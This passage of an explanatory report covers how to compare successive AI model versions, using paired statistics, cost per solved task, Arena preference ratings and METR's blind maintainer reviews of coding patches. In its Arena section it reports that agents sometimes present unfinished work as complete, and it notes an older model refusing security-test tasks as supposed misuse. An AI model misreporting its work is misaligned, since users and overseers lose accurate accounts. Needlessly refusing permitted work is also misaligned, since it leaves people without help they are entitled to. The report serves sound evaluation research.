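The chance of a split at least this uneven is between 2% and 4%, depending on the exact method. The models and their scores are the same as in the first calculation, but that calculation included the uncertainty from the new version possibly having easier tasks. Pairing removes this uncertainty because both versions had the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty and recommends that developers publish paired differences whenever they compare models.

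Pairing helps more when fewer results change. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found a rule of thumb for tests with one attempt per task. Near a score of 80%, the rule predicts about 80 changed results in 500, not 45. If the same gain of 15 tasks came from 48 new successes and 33 new failures, *z* would be 15/√81, or about 1.7, and the improvement would no longer be significant. Two closely related versions may well differ on fewer tasks than a typical pair of models, but a reader can't assume so without task-by-task results.

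Repeated attempts at each task help further because they reduce prediction noise, the random variation in a model's answers. Wang distinguishes this from data noise, the random variation in which tasks the benchmark includes. Prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. In one SWE-bench Verified comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, treating the scores as separate samples showed no meaningful difference. Pairing the results by task gave a *z* of 1.7, and also averaging each model's results over five consecutive stages of its training raised it to 3.5.

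The old version might have solved some of the 30 newly solved tasks in the example if it had tried again. If it solves 60 of the tasks half the time, a second run would change about 30 results, about 15 of them from failure to success. The paired test can establish that the new version is better on tasks like these, but only several attempts per task by both versions can show that the new one solves problems the old one couldn't.

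### When the machine changes the score

Statistical tests don't correct for differences in the computers on which the agents run. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment that ran one Claude model with one harness on the tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, changing only the computing resources across six settings. The strictest setting stopped a task's software as soon as it used more memory than the benchmark recommends, and the most generous had no cap.

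The score was six points higher with no cap on resources than under the strictest setting. As the cap rose to about three times the recommended resources, crashes fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, crashes fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost four more points because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory.

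One task requires a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, and under the strict memory limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others implement the mathematics themselves, which needs little memory. A new version that switched approaches could therefore gain or lose the task because of the memory limit, even if both versions ran on identical hardware. Comparisons are safer when both versions have enough memory for either approach.

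The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when busy, but it has not measured this. It recommends scepticism about leads under three points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. That is sensible advice for comparing scores from two different announcements, but a tester who runs both versions on the same machines, with repeated attempts and paired results, can trust smaller differences.

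Terminal-Bench has since used the method from Anthropic's experiment to set the resources for version 4.0, and it raised the time limit to eight hours for every task so that frontier models would rarely run out of time. It also removed eight tasks, two of them because the latest models all solved them in five out of five attempts. Such removals keep a benchmark useful for telling strong models apart. On an older edition, Terminal-Bench found a gap of only 4.9 points between Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in the same harness. But removing tasks also changes what a score means. Under the benchmark's new numbering, a change in the first digit means that testers should run their models again, so an old model's published score on version 3.0 cannot serve as a baseline for a new model's score on 4.0.

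## Cost, speed and reasoning effort

A controlled comparison can show that a new version solves more tasks under the same limits. Someone paying for the work also needs to know how much each solution costs and how long it takes. Both can improve without the model becoming more capable.

### From the price of a token to the cost of a solved task

The cost per solved task depends on three quantities:

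cost per solved task = (price per token × tokens per attempt) / share of attempts that succeed

The part in brackets is the cost per attempt. Suppose a new version costs 20% less per token, uses 50% more tokens per attempt, and succeeds in 60% of attempts instead of 40%. Each attempt then costs 20% more (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), but each solved task costs 20% less (1.2 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.8).

Developers also charge different prices for input, cached input and output tokens. Amplifying, which lists model prices, recorded OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens (text the model has recently processed) and $10 per million output tokens. The cached price matters a great deal for agents, because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model in every round. An agent that works for 100 rounds with an average prompt of 100,000 tokens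 uses ten million input tokens. If 9.8 million of them are cached, they cost $0.98, the remaining input costs $0.40, and 60,000 tokens of output cost $0.60. The total is $1.98, compared with $20.60 without caching.

A developer can therefore cut users' bills sharply by changing only the cached price. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested successive Claude models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, with three attempts at each. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57 of 63 attempts for $146, and Fable 5.1 in 58 for $75. The cost per success fell from $2.56 to $1.29, but Anthropic had cut the cached price by 75% between the two versions, which may explain much of the drop. The tasks were too easy to show much difference in ability, since Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 at least once. The only clear sign of a new ability came from a task worded like a report from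 a security test, which Fable 5 had failed three times. Kryukov and Petrov suggest that Fable 5.1 is less likely to mistake such work for misuse, which would be a change in caution rather than programming skill.

Models marketed as cheap can be expensive to use. Datacurve's leaderboard for *DeepSWE v1.1* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, at 276,000 output tokens and $7.34 per attempt, with a pass rate of 37%. GPT-5.4 used 71,000 output tokens, cost $5.65 per attempt and passed 52%. Each solved task therefore cost $19.84 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $10.87 with GPT-5.4. Across the agents in Datacurve's first round of tests, cost, running time and output tokens each varied about tenfold, and VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that none of them correlated strongly with the pass rate.

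### Successive versions on SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives costs for several pairs of successive model versions. It divides 36 programming problems into 196 stages, called checkpoints, and at each checkpoint the agent must extend its own earlier code. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes.

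A checkpoint is a core pass if the program does what the instructions explicitly describe. A strict pass also requires the program to handle errors and less obvious cases correctly, and to keep everything from earlier checkpoints working.

In early results from February 2026, on 93 checkpoints, two model upgrades both raised the core pass rate, but only one lowered the cost per core pass. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the core pass rate rose from 44.6% to 53.8%, but the cost per checkpoint rose from $2.64 to $3.47, so the cost per core pass rose from $5.92 to $6.45. From GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.3 Codex, the core pass rate rose from 36.6% to 51.6% and the cost per checkpoint fell from $3.21 to $3.14, so the cost per core pass fell from $8.77 to $6.09.

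The full benchmark gives the following results, with numbers of passes worked out from the published percentages:

| Model | Core passes | Strict passes | Total cost | Cost per core pass | Cost per strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 113 | 18 | $492 | $4.36 | $27.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 132 | 19 | $621 | $4.70 | $32.67 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 110 | 19 | $167 | $1.52 | $8.80 |
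| GPT-5.3 Codex | 119 | 22 | $130 | $1.09 | $5.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 123 | 21 | $141 | $1.15 | $6.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 131 | 29 | $296 | $2.26 | $10.19 |

In February, GPT-5.2 Codex cost more per core pass than Opus 4.5, but in these results it costs about a third as much. The problem set had grown, and the testers may have counted cached tokens differently. But the cost per core pass still rises from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and falls from GPT-5.2 Codex to 5.3 Codex. Cost comparisons are more reliable between two versions from the same developer than between rival models, because an accounting error is likely to affect both versions in the same way.

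Opus 4.6 made 19 more core passes than Opus 4.5 and cost $128 more, or $6.76 for each extra pass. It also took almost twice as long per checkpoint. It may have solved harder checkpoints by working longer, but the figures would also fit a model that spent more on every checkpoint and became more reliable at the kind it could already solve. Its strict passes rose by only one, so there is little sign of progress at the higher standard.

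GPT-5.3 Codex cost 22% less than its predecessor and did at least as well, so it was a clear improvement for a buyer. But the saving is evidence of efficiency rather than of an ability to solve harder problems, and the nine additional core passes out of 196 could be luck.

GPT-5.5 showed the best sign of solving harder problems, with eight more strict passes than GPT-5.4. It also had the largest increase in cost per strict pass, at 51%. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* notes that OpenAI had advertised GPT-5.5 as scoring higher than GPT-5.4 with fewer tokens, but on SlopCodeBench it cost twice as much. A version that starts to solve harder problems will often cost more per solved task, because those problems take more work.

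None of these comparisons completely isolates the effect of the model, because Orlanski and colleagues ran each model in the earliest version of its developer's harness that supported it, so the harness often changed too. The table also gives only one run per model, so readers can't distinguish problems a model can't solve from problems it solves only some of the time. No model solved any of the 36 problems from beginning to end, and the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page lists no model newer than GPT-5.5.

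Orlanski and colleagues also found that the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, an increase that single-task benchmarks don't measure. Agents that had written more code tended to cost more to run at the next checkpoint (a correlation of 0.50). A new version that solves the same task in fewer lines may therefore save its user money months later.

### Three measures of speed

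Developers and testers measure speed as the time to first output, the number of tokens per second after that, or the time to finish a whole task. For an agent, the three are related roughly as follows:

time to finish = rounds × (time to first output + tokens per round / tokens per second + time for tools to run)

Suppose an agent needs 40 rounds to finish a task. In each round, it waits 3 seconds for the model to start, spends 10 seconds generating 500 tokens at 50 per second, and spends 12 seconds running tests, so the task takes 1,000 seconds. A new version of the model that generates tokens twice as fast takes 800 seconds, which is only a fifth less. A version that generates tokens at the old speed but needs half as many rounds takes 500 seconds.

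OpenAI estimated in a simulation on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0 that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Astra also scored higher, 72.6% against 65.7%, so giving up sooner can't be the only reason it was faster. The score alone doesn't show whether its extra successes were on harder tasks.

Models that cost about the same can also differ greatly in speed. On SlopCodeBench, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 had the same share of strict passes and cost almost the same per checkpoint, $0.74 and $0.72, but Kimi took 27 minutes per checkpoint and GPT-5.4 took eight. Some of that difference may come from the companies' servers rather than the models. Datacurve has stopped reporting running times for DeepSWE because they depend so heavily on the test machine and on how busy the developer's service is.

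### The cost-performance frontier

Many benchmarks now publish charts of score against cost, with a point for each model or for each of its effort settings. A point is on the cost-performance frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other point scores at least as high for less money, or higher for the same money.

A new version can score higher and cost less to run. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, on its page for the *Claude Code* harness, reports results for two models on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42% for $332, and Opus 4.5 scored 78% for $87. The cost per solved task fell to about a seventh, though these totals don't show how much of the drop came from lower prices.

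A single model's score and cost can also change when the user changes the reasoning effort. A chart of the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks from June 2026 showed Claude Fable 5 rising from about 11.5% at low effort to about 31% at max, with a higher cost at each step. GPT-5.5 stayed at 5 to 6% at every setting, and Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower at max than at the level below.

If a new version scores higher and costs more at its default setting, the old version might have matched it at a higher effort setting. To check, a tester can run both versions at every effort setting and plot score against cost for each. If the new curve is above the old one at the same cost, the new version scores higher for the same money. However, only scores above the old version's best at any cost are evidence that the new version solves problems the old one couldn't, or solves them more reliably.

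The frontier also depends on which score the chart uses. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports the output-token cost per task for the three models that tied at 34.7%: $2.98 for Claude Fable 5, $1.80 for Claude Opus 5 and $0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By that score, Fable 5 is the worst value of the three. But each model attempted every task three times, and Fable 5 solved the most tasks at least once and the most tasks all three times. A user with unusually hard problems might reasonably pay three times as much for it as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

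### Choosing which effort setting to report

Testers handle effort settings differently. Kryukov and Petrov used each model's default, and FrontierSWE runs every model at maximum effort. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every available setting and reported the setting with the best average.

Reporting only each model's best setting favours models with more settings, partly because of chance. Suppose two models are equally good at all their settings, but luck typically moves each measured score by two points. The best of five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of two about 1.1 points too high, so a model with five settings will appear more than a point better than a model with two. The model with more settings can also have a real advantage if it offers a very expensive setting that its rival doesn't, but a customer who leaves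 it at its default will get neither benefit.

Epoch AI avoids the problem in its DeepSWE data by listing each effort level separately, with its cost, tokens and number of steps. Data in this form is much more useful for comparing versions but expensive to produce. Datacurve planned 2,260 attempts for Fable 5 alone, which matches four attempts at each of 113 tasks at five effort levels.

### Cheap models and hard tasks

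A model can have the lowest cost per solved task and still be unable to do the work a customer needs. For example, a test might contain 50 easy tasks and 10 hard ones. A cheap model that costs $0.10 per attempt and solves only the easy tasks would cost $6 for all 60 attempts, or $0.12 per solved task. An expensive model that costs $2 per attempt and solves all 60 would cost $2 per solved task. The cheap model's cost per solved task is about 17 times lower, but it would not solve the 10 hard tasks even with a larger budget.

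A model can have a low cost per solution and still solve fewer problems. On Senior SWE-Bench, the open model MiniMax M3 solved 20 tasks (21.1%) and used $0.09 of output tokens per task, or $0.43 per solution. Fable 5 solved 33 tasks at $8.59 per solution. GPT-5.3 Spark, a small and fast OpenAI model, has the lowest cost per core pass of the 15 models in the SlopCodeBench study, at $0.65, and takes only 2.4 minutes per checkpoint. But it made only six strict passes, compared with 22 for GPT-5.3 Codex, and its cost per strict pass was slightly higher.

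DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a more recent example, as its gap behind Claude Opus 5.5 more than doubled when Cognition made FrontierCode harder. On Cognition's cost chart for version 2.0, Opus 5.5 is at the expensive end of the frontier and several OpenAI and Anthropic models are at the cheaper end. GPT-6.1 Sol does especially well for its cost.

A cheap model is often the sensible choice for routine work. On the Rails tasks, GLM 5.3 Flash succeeded in 52 of 63 attempts for a total of $3.31. Fable 5.1 succeeded in six more and cost $75.

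### When cheap attempts add up to a better result

A cheap model can sometimes outperform an expensive one because the user can afford to run it several times. AI Productivity gives an example from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of real coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of problems on a single attempt, at $1.12 per problem. Step-3.5-Flash solved 59.6% on a single attempt, at $0.14 per problem, but it solved 71.9% at least once in five attempts, which cost $0.70 per problem in total.

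Step-3.5-Flash's advantage disappears if both models get five attempts and cost doesn't matter. Opus 4.6 solved 70.2% under those conditions, and the percentages fit a set of 57 problems, so the gap between the models is one problem. Step-3.5-Flash was the better choice at a fixed budget because it was cheaper, but the lower cost probably didn't make it more capable.

The user also needs a way to tell which of the five answers is right. If each attempt at a task has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A user with a perfect checker would therefore get a correct answer 67% of the time, while a user with no checker would have to pick an answer at random and would be right only 20% of the time.

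Most real checkers, such as a project's own tests, fall in between. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. After up to five attempts, the user has a correct answer 58% of the time and a wrong one 23%. On a much harder task, where each attempt succeeds only 2% of the time, an accepted answer has a 17% chance of being right (0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1)). Unless the checker is very good, extra attempts therefore help least on the hardest tasks, where a more capable model would be most valuable.

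### Prices at constant performance

Matching what older models could do has become much cheaper. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the price of reaching a fixed score on six benchmarks fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a narrower range, a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that by August 2026, developers' budget models matched the flagship models of one quarter earlier on most benchmarks of agentic and professional work.

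Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline, using 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores from January 2025 to July 2026. Prices of the same models fell by only about 7% a year. After adjusting for capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), entirely because the models on sale became more capable. Zhu's estimate is probably lower partly because it measures prices across the market, whereas a single cheap new model can set a new lowest price for a given score.

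Zhu's estimate also depends on which benchmarks he uses to measure capability. Excluding six possibly contaminated benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of his three statistical treatments it reduced the estimated yearly price decline by about as much as his entire main estimate. His data also do not establish that the price of a completed task fell at constant quality. A buyer who sees a lower price per token on a new version should therefore measure what completed tasks cost.

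## Human judgement of the output

The cost per solved task depends on what counts as solved, and most benchmarks use hidden tests to decide that. People can judge things that these tests don't measure, such as whether an app is pleasant to use or whether a change fits the rest of a project. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare two models' work and vote for the better, mostly judging what they can see on the screen. METR has instead asked maintainers of open-source projects to read and review agents' code. Neither group knows which model it is judging, so the model's reputation can't sway the result.

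### How votes become ratings

Researchers launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, then renamed it LMArena and later Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because it depends on the opponents. A model that wins 60% of its votes against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins 50% against the best. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that gives each AI model a strength, β:

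P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time-horizon curve. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and Arena converts them to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer the stronger model about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means that they prefer it about 91% of the time.

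A rating measures how often people prefer a model's answers, not how many problems it can solve. If the old and new versions both answer a question correctly, voters have to choose between them for some other reason, such as layout. If both are wrong, a voter who can't check may pick the more confident answer. A more fluent version can therefore get a higher rating without solving more problems.

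### Style control

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to remove this effect from the ratings. They wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. They added four terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)

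Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one feature of style: length in tokens, or the number of headings, bold phrases or lists. The regression estimates each γ and the models' strengths from the votes. A large γ means that voters favour the corresponding feature whichever model uses it.

The difference in length is relative to the total length of the two answers:

*z*₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

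Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

Suppose a new version is no more accurate than the old one but writes 300 tokens where the old version and all its rivals write 100. Then *z*₁ is 200/400 = 0.5. If γ₁ is 0.4, length adds 0.2 to the expression inside σ, and the new version wins 55% of votes against equally good rivals. Its rating would rise by about 35 points without style control, but with style control the regression attributes the extra wins to length and the rating does not change.

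On the real votes, GPT-4o-mini fell below most frontier models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. On harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first with OpenAI's leading chat model. Length mattered much more than the other three features.

Li and colleagues warn that their method can't prove what caused a vote. Some answers are longer because the model worked through the problem step by step, which also makes them more likely to be right, so style control may subtract part of a real improvement. It can also fail to remove some of the effect of fluency, because the four features don't capture a confident or flattering tone. Comparing both ratings is more useful than relying on either alone. If a new version gains 35 points without style control and none with it, it has probably improved mainly in presentation.

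Speed and habit influence votes too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for loading time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began in May 2026 to count votes that it collects by interrupting ordinary chats with a comparison. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model they had just been using. Arena added a term for each bias, as it had for style.

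### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that some developers had an unfair advantage on Chatbot Arena. It combined data on two million votes and 243 models, and found that developers could test unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. The best of many scores is partly due to luck, so publishing only that score overstates how good the model is.

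Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, which the companies could use to train models that suit Arena's voters. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

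LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. LMArena calculated that choosing the best of 50 variants, with 3,000 votes each, inflates a rating by only about 11 points, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. It objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show what human voters would do. It also said that any developer could test variants privately, and that Cohere had tested nine.

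A rough calculation supports LMArena on the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance typically moves a rating by about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would look about 14 points too strong. For Meta's 27 variants, with 2,000 votes each, the figure would be about 15 points. Voters would prefer a model with a 15-point lead only 52% of the time, but some new versions lead their predecessors by no more than that. When the critics submitted the same model twice, it received ratings of 1069 and 1054. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, but a developer with many private variants can exploit this kind of chance variation.

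If 27 variants really do differ, choosing the one with the most votes selects for whatever voters like. More votes can't correct this, because later voters will like it as well. In April 2025 Arena complained that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version to the site. More votes would have confirmed that the customised version was popular without showing that it solved more problems.

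Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still allows private variants. A developer can see an unreleased model's results privately and withdraw the model. If the model later goes on sale, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for a score that was high by luck, but the policy doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' main demand, that developers be unable to hide scores.

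### Votes on coding work

For coding, Arena's voters now compare working apps rather than text. LMArena introduced this system in November 2025 and describes it in *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*. A user asks for something like a text editor with a dark mode, two models build it as agents, and the user tries both versions before voting. Voters consider whether the app works, how easy it is to use, how closely it matches the request, and its design and "taste".

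This is a better test than reading two blocks of code, because a voter will notice if a button does nothing. But it covers a narrow part of software work, mostly new web apps, while the hard part of a professional's job is often repairing an old system without breaking it. Arena sorted more than 250,000 of these requests, and the largest category, at about 29%, was for something modelled on an existing product or interface, such as a Windows 95 desktop. Others were for games, dashboards and marketing sites. Counting headings and bold phrases can't separate substance from style here, because the style is in the app's colours, layout and animation.

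Coding ratings can also make small differences look large. On June 19, 2026, Arena (2026) had 391,241 votes on 90 models, with Claude Fable 5 in first place at 1654. GLM-5.2, an open model that cost less than a tenth as much per token, had 1593. The 61-point lead means voters would choose Fable 5's app over GLM-5.2's about 59% of the time. The rating doesn't show whether those who chose GLM-5.2's app did so because Fable 5's was broken or because they preferred the colours.

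In June 2026 Arena added a leaderboard for agents that doesn't use votes between pairs. Arena assigns a model at random to each user's session and compares what happens with different models. For coding work, it now combines four signals:

- Task Completion is whether the user marks the task as a success or a failure.
- Praise vs Complaint is whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints.
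- Steerability is how well the agent follows the user's instructions and corrections.
- Bash Reliability is how rarely the agent makes mistakes on the command line.

Random assignment makes this a kind of controlled experiment on people's real work. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers about 1.06 million sessions up to November 22, including two pairs of older and newer models at maximum reasoning effort:

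| Model | Coding Index | Task Completion | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,263 | 1,243 | $16.98 | 30 min |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,279 | 1,298 | $13.43 | 27 min |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 | 19 min |

Fable 5.2 is well ahead of Fable 5.1 on both scores, which fits its large gain on OWE-Bench, but it costs twice as much and takes twice as long per task. GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher index than GPT-6 Astra but a lower Task Completion score, so its gain must come from the other signals, such as fewer complaints. The drop in Task Completion may be due to chance, because GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the leaderboard for only a few days. Its clearest improvement was that it cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra, but someone who saw only the index would conclude that it was better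 at coding.

Task Completion is the closest of the four to a count of solved problems, but it relies on users noticing when something is wrong. An agent that writes a more convincing report could therefore gain approvals without completing more tasks. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete. It tracks this behaviour in a separate index, which it used to base on users' objections. In November 2026 it began having language models from several developers read whole sessions instead, partly to catch failures that users don't notice, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). The measured failure rates generally rose after the change.

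### Maintainers reviewing code blind

A good report is less likely to satisfy a maintainer, because reviewing a proposed change means reading the code. In March 2026 METR published a study of how many AI agents' patches that passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark would be good enough to merge. Four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, written by five models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

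The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or asked for changes and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainers may sometimes have guessed, since AI code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a human patch from years earlier. They also reviewed several models' patches for the same task. METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient as they went.

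To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so some of these refusals reflect personal taste or standards that have since changed. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 50%.

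After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 points lower on average with the maintainers than with the automated grader (standard error 2.7). The gap was 34.9 points without the adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not mergeable even after METR allowed for the reviewers' strictness. The results were very similar when METR counted as mergeable any patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way there, so the gap was not just a matter of small finishing touches.

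The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the model in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But the same divisor applies to every model, so it affects the size of the gap much more than the order of the models.

METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable, so if some of those patches were good, the real gap is smaller than 24 points. In a small check, maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the grader had rejected a valid patch. That is surprisingly few, given that OpenAI's audit found serious faults in most of the Verified tasks that o3 often failed.

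The models were at a disadvantage because each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor whose patch needs work usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. However, METR made the patches easier to accept by telling reviewers to ignore missing tests, though real projects often require tests, as FrontierCode does.

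### From functional failures to code-quality complaints

The reasons for rejection are more useful than the overall gap for judging what each new version improved. METR sorted the failures by seriousness. The most serious were patches that failed the automated tests, followed by patches that passed them but didn't fix the issue or broke something else. The least serious was poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style that didn't match the project.

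METR also used the benchmark's estimates of how long each task takes a person to calculate 50% time horizons, once with the tests as judge and once with the maintainers:

| Model | Reviewed patches that passed the tests | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
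| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

Many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests, and the maintainers accepted many more too. But the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly solving the problem, so some of the newer model's gain on the benchmark came from code that didn't work. OpenAI's audit of Verified was unlikely to find the weak tests that let these patches through, because it concentrated on tasks that a model had failed.

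Opus 4 had nine more patches pass the tests than 3.7 Sonnet, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Many patches had moved from failing the tests to having no fault worse than poor code quality. Opus 4 was solving more of the problems, but its code wasn't good enough for maintainers to merge many more of the solutions. For a developer who is willing to tidy up the code, that is still a real improvement in what the model can do.

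Only three more of Sonnet 4.5's patches passed the tests than Opus 4's, and most of the improvement was in code quality. Someone comparing only benchmark scores would have thought the models nearly equal, though a maintainer would have had less to correct in Sonnet 4.5's patches. This improvement counts as solving harder problems only if "harder" includes meeting a higher standard of code quality on bugs that the previous model could already fix.

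Test results and maintainers' judgements can differ widely, as they did for GPT-5. It passed about as many tests as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models', and its horizon according to maintainers was no longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The horizons are rough because most tasks in Verified are short and similar in length. METR considers the large gap between the two columns reliable, but not the changes from one model to the next.

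### Whether merge rates stopped improving

METR also found that the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. If the two were rising at the same speed, chance would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. METR called this weak evidence that mergeability was improving more slowly.

The result depends heavily on which models and repositories are included. Without GPT-5, which wasn't the top model on Verified when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, which is too large to tell whether the automated score or the merge rate rose faster. The difference was above 20 points a year for Sphinx and pytest, but for scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the automated score.

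The merge rate also improved, but more slowly. Before METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, the automated score rose 15.5 points a year faster than the merge rate. The adjustment divides the merge rate by 0.68 and leaves the automated score unchanged, so the differences before and after it imply that the automated score rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted merge rate by about 18.

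Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post about METR's data, drew the much bolder conclusion that models' programming abilities had not improved for over a year. The blogger thought the merge rates looked flat from early 2025 onwards, and tested this by leaving out each of the five models in turn and predicting its merge rate from the other four. The post based its conclusion on a constant rate having the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a steadily rising line.

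Five data points are too few to support that conclusion. The square roots of those scores are typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 points, so the constant was more accurate by about a point and a half. The test also puts a rising line at a disadvantage, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the other four models, which all appeared within about seven months of each other. Predicting its merge rate means extending the line back eight months from the others, which turns small irregularities in their results into a large error.

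The release dates determine the size of this handicap. With 95 tasks, chance alone would scatter adjusted merge rates by about 7 points around their true values, and real differences between models add to that. If the scatter is 7 points, a constant will on average beat a rising line unless the true rise is faster than about 13 points a year. If it is 10 points, the threshold is about 19 points a year. The test could therefore easily miss a rise of 18 points a year, the rate that METR's figures imply.

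The five models also come from different product lines. Three are Claude Sonnets, Anthropic's mid-priced line at the time, one is a more expensive Claude Opus, and one is OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5's poor code quality lowers the later part of the chart, but that doesn't show whether Claude had improved. Among the three Sonnets, the horizon based on maintainers' judgements goes from two minutes to six and then eight. Those numbers are too rough to prove a steady rise, but they don't suggest that progress had stopped.

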